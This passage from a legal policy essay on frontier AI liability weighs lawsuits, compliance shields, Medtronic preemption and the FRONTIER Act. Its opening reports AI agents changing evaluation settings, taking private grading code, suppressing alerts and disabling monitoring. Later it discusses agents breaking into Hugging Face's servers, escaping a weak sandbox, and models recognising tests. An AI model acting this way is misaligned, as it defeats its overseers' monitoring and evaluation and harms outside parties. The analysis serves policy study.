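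This is a realistic possibility, because something similar happened inside OpenAI at about the same time. On 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the complaint. No outsider had a loss to sue over in either case, yet a model that can switch off its monitors may be more dangerous than one that enters another company's servers and gets caught.

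Incidents like these are the best argument for a reporting rule based on what a model did. They also come closest to SB 53's fourth kind of critical safety incident, deceiving the developer. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether its agents had deceived it and whether the risk of catastrophe had risen "materially". A company judging its own product can often find a reason not to report.

### Could Hugging Face sue?

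Hugging Face probably has a claim of its own, though there is no public sign that it has filed one. It cannot sue under SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce. The state's suit may not help it much either. *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) generally limits restitution under the Unfair Competition Law to money or property that the defendant took from the victim. Restitution therefore probably would not cover any money Hugging Face paid engineers and security consultants to investigate the attack, because OpenAI never received it.

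The computer-crime laws look more promising. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over unauthorised access if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. But the access must be intentional, and California's similar law requires it to be knowing. OpenAI would argue that none of its staff intended or knew of the attack while it was happening. Because legislators were writing about human hackers, they did not need to consider whether an agent's purpose counts as its developer's, and a court would then have to decide.

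A negligence claim would not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI ran the test carelessly, and the evidence of earlier escapes, if true, would strongly support that. The kind of loss makes the claim difficult. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they lost because of a nearby gas leak that had not damaged their property. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that an intrusion into its servers is closer to property damage than to lost income.

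A strict liability claim would test Weil's argument that developing frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. Hugging Face would be an unusually good claimant because it had no contract with OpenAI for the test, no customer misused the model, and OpenAI admits that its agents broke in. The free-speech defence in *Garcia* would be hard to raise, since breaking into a server is conduct, even if the agents produced text in the process.

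Even a successful claim might bring only a small award. If the clean-up cost Hugging Face $3 million, ordinary damages would be about that much, even though the same agents might have broken into a hospital or a power company instead. Weil proposes punitive damages to make developers pay for that larger risk.

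## Should meeting the rules protect a developer from being sued?

Suppose a licensed auditor had approved OpenAI's testing procedures a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, the judge would have to decide how much the approval should count in OpenAI's favor. Many people want both advance rules and lawsuits, and they disagree mainly about this question.

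A legislature has three options. It can make compliance a complete defense, so that the judge dismisses the case. It can let the developer offer its compliance as evidence of care, which a jury may reject. Or it can have courts treat a breach of the rules as proof of fault, or at least presume fault from it. The last two are compatible, and European and American law mostly combine them.

### When a breach counts against the company

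Under Article 10 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory EU or national safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The company can rebut this presumption. The claimant must still show that the defect caused the damage, though the court presumes this too if the damage is typical of such a defect.

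Suppose a developer neglects its duty under the AI Act to protect a model against theft, and a thief uses the model to shut down a hospital's ventilators. A dead patient's family could argue that the duty exists to prevent such harm. If the developer had also failed to adopt a copyright policy, that breach would not help their case. It is less clear whether a duty to evaluate a model counts as a product safety requirement, because it governs the company's conduct rather than the product's performance. The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide that question.

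The presumption also helps more when the rule behind it is specific. A family could prove much more easily that a developer missed a required accuracy figure than that it failed to reach an "appropriate" level.

Compliance gives companies little protection under the Directive. A court takes safety requirements into account, but a product that meets them all can still be defective. Under Article 11, compliance with the law is a defence only if it caused the defect. If a statute required every model to have an emergency access route for officials, and hackers used that route, the developer might have this defence.

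American courts reach similar results. In many states, breaking a safety statute establishes negligence if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of accident. In California, the violation only creates a presumption of negligence, which a company can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

American courts usually treat compliance as a minimum, because a rule may be out of date or may not address the danger that hurt the claimant. Texas law is more generous to manufacturers. It presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the product met mandatory federal safety standards covering the risk. The claimant can defeat the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

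### Two Medtronic cases

The main American precedent for a full shield comes from medical devices. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. The Supreme Court has twice ruled on whether this stops injured patients from suing, and the answer depended on how closely the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had examined the device.

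Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the device because it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That process took an average of 20 hours and did not establish that the design was safe, so the Supreme Court let her claims proceed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996).

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery. The catheter had received premarket approval, a process that took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours per application, compared with 20 hours for the less rigorous 510(k) review. The agency had weighed the catheter's benefits against its risks, and Medtronic could not change the design without permission. The Court held that the 1976 law barred the Riegels' claims. Patients may still sue if a manufacturer broke the federal requirements.

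In *Riegel*, the Court reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. The same could happen in a lawsuit over a chatbot that gives good medical advice to millions of people and terrible advice to one. The Court's reasoning is the best argument against always giving juries the final say.

But this protection also covered products that later failed. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, because some were fracturing. Doctors had already implanted about 268,000 leads. The FDA had approved the leads as a change to an earlier device, and federal courts dismissed the main group of lawsuits because of *Riegel*. Medtronic eventually paid a settlement, but by then the patients had lost most of their bargaining power.

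No frontier model has been through anything like premarket approval. A safety framework that a developer writes and publishes under California's SB 53 gets even less official scrutiny than the device cleared in *Lohr*, because no agency has to approve it. Staying below a compute threshold is an even weaker defence, because it shows only how much computation went into the model.

### A reason to volunteer

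An early version of California's SB 813 would have given AI developers certified by a state-approved private body a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The enacted version dropped that defence and treats an audit only as evidence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a narrower protection, which would cover certified developers only against suits over customers' misuse.

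The strongest argument for a liability shield is that it can persuade companies to accept stricter testing than they would otherwise choose. Suppose a developer expects to pay $60 million a year in damages and legal fees. A voluntary testing programme would cost $40 million a year and prevent a quarter of the harm, reducing that bill to $45 million. Joining would save the developer only $15 million, so it stays out. If joining also gave it a full shield, it would save $60 million and have a reason to join.

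The public might gain from this too. If few victims sue, the total losses of all victims could be $400 million a year, and the programme would prevent $100 million of that. People who are still hurt would lose their compensation, but a public fund could pay them, as the federal vaccine programme does.

Protecting developers who meet the rules also gives them certainty. One jury might find a developer liable because its model answered a question about drug doses, while another might find a developer liable because a similar model refused. A developer cannot satisfy both juries, and a large company can survive contradictory verdicts more easily than a small one. If officials have approved a way of handling such questions, it is somewhat unfair to punish a company for using it.

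But the incentive argument depends on testing being voluntary. A law that requires every large developer to have an audit doesn't need to offer immunity as a reward. Legislators could still offer immunity to developers that test more than the law requires, but they would need to know that the extra testing was worth the claims people could no longer bring.

### If the test was wrong

A legal shield protects developers only for products that passed the test, so the harm it does depends on how often dangerous products pass. Suppose a test catches six of ten dangerous models. The other four go on sale, and a full shield would stop their victims from suing. If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only two, the shield would cover eight dangerous models. The victims would have the best evidence that the test had failed, but they could not bring it to court.

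A full shield from lawsuits would also give companies more reason to choose lenient auditors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Bullock (2026) expects auditors paid by AI companies to compete by being undemanding unless regulators set proper standards. Bullock sees the uncertain threat of later lawsuits as the main restraint on this under Illinois's audit law. A full shield would remove that restraint.

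Any liability shield should therefore be narrow. It could cover only the danger the auditor tested for, so that passing a biology test would not protect a developer in a suicide case. It could also end if the model changed substantially or the company failed to report a danger it knew about. With those limits, a reliable test might justify a shield for one well-understood risk. Current tests of frontier models are too easy to game, and too poor at ruling out rare failures, to justify a general shield. Compliance should count as evidence of care, and should carry more weight when the test was stricter.

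### Two federal bills

Congress has been considering a national version of these rules. In June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption means federal law displaces state law. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act.

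The table draws on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and, for the earlier draft, on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $50 million | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for two tiers of larger companies |
| Audits | Every six months for large developers | Yearly for large developers; at least every six months, by a licensed verifier, for very large ones |
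| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Left to states and ordinary courts | General laws and rules on how people offer or use AI | General laws, child safety, rules for users of AI and government purchasing |

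The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. A company with a huge research budget and few customers could therefore escape the strictest audits.

The licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's precautions were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would require a report when a developer lost control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement fits the Hugging Face break-in better than SB 53 does, but it would also apply only above 10^26 FLOP.

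King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Licensing should make it easier to update the tests as models change. It would also make full protection from lawsuits harder to justify, because two verifiers could use different methods and reach different conclusions about similar models.

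The standard verifiers would apply is another reason for caution. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while a negligence court asks whether the company skipped a precaution worth taking. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits and has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. It easily meets the bill's standard. But if a $200 million precaution would have removed the risk, leaving it out was careless, and a shield based on the audit would still protect the company from liability.

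### Which state laws would go?

Bullock thinks the June draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but would have done more harm than good because it displaced too much state law. Courts would probably have looked at what a state law did in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the Court treated the ban as a forbidden attempt to regulate slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, courts might have struck down a child-safety law for chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models.

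The FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the change met the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which now supports the bill. The bill would probably still override the disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, though it bars states from imposing "new" obligations and does not make clear whether that includes older ones. SB 813 might largely survive because it is voluntary for developers. The bill would probably bar Governor Newsom's proposal for mandatory outside testing, but it might allow a basic rule on how to contain dangerous agents.

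The most serious problem is a gap in the rules for efficiently trained models. The bill's federal duties begin at 10^26 FLOP, but its ban on state rules covers developers of any AI model. A developer that trained a frontier model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have no federal duty to report an incident, and no state could impose one. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The bill would also let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

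Supporters want one national standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that one standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules and give developers "clear rules of the road". That is a reasonable aim for companies that the federal rules cover, but a much less persuasive reason to leave other developers with no frontier rules.

### What would remain for the courts

Neither proposal expressly shields developers from lawsuits. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Injured people could not sue under the act, but they could still bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims. California could probably continue its case against OpenAI, since consumer-protection and nuisance law apply to every kind of business.

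The bill's wording might still give developers some protection from lawsuits. It bars any state "requirement" on the subjects it covers, and in *Riegel* the Supreme Court read that word to include duties that courts enforce through damages. A developer could argue that a verdict for failing to disclose a catastrophic risk is such a requirement. The claimant would reply that the bill preserves generally applicable laws. The claimant's reading is probably better, but such clauses do not always save a claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag even though the federal statute preserved common-law liability. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices, and the Court thought a verdict requiring airbags would defeat that plan. Congress could reduce the doubt by stating that an audit does not bar a claim for damages.

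The bill does limit lawsuits against licensed verifiers. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct. A bank that lost $2 billion in the catastrophe could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had been careless.

One practical reason to protect verifiers from lawsuits is that a firm that earned $5 million from an audit could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and few experts would accept the work if one mistake could ruin them. The government could also revoke the licence of a verifier that missed a serious weakness. But a protected verifier would depend on its clients for income and face little risk of being sued by people those clients harmed. Capping damages at several times the audit fee would give verifiers a financial reason to be careful while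 keeping the work insurable.

The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and there seems to be no public report of a vote since. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

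Two other proposals also compete with it. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Three House members announced their own outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

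### Evidence in both directions

If complying with safety rules does not fully protect a developer from being sued, the rules can help courts decide lawsuits more accurately. A claimant can compare what the developer promised in its published framework with what it did. An incident report can show that the developer knew about a danger before the claimant was hurt.

An audit may be the most useful document for a plaintiff. Suppose a verifier warns in March that a company's sandbox is weak, the company postpones the repair, and its agents escape in July. The audit report would show that the company knew about the fault and how to fix it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier in writing how it planned to respond, and would have to keep the full report for at least five years. The bill exempts reports held by the government from freedom-of-information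 requests, but a judge could still order the developer to produce its copy in a lawsuit.

This could make companies less candid. A developer that expects to see an audit in court may press for vague wording or prefer to hear criticism by phone. American law on transport accidents offers a compromise. Claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in a damages suit, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Legislators writing AI law could similarly keep an auditor's opinions out of court while letting claimants use test results, incident logs and the dates the company received warnings.

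Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but does not protect employees from retaliation. An engineer who knew that a company had misled its auditor might therefore stay silent, leaving regulators and claimants without the evidence.

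Lawsuits can also inform regulators, as one did with General Motors' ignition switches. Brooke Melton died in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer discovered that GM had redesigned the ignition switch without changing the part number. The old switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Federal regulators had twice considered investigating airbag failures in these cars and decided not to. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths.

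The Cobalt's maker had to certify that the car met federal safety standards, as with every new car. If that certificate had fully protected the company from lawsuits, a judge might have dismissed the Meltons' case before their engineer examined the switch. But the family's first settlement, in 2013, was confidential, and the recall came only the following year. A law on frontier AI could require developers to send regulators any evidence of a serious defect that emerges in a lawsuit, even if the settlement is confidential.
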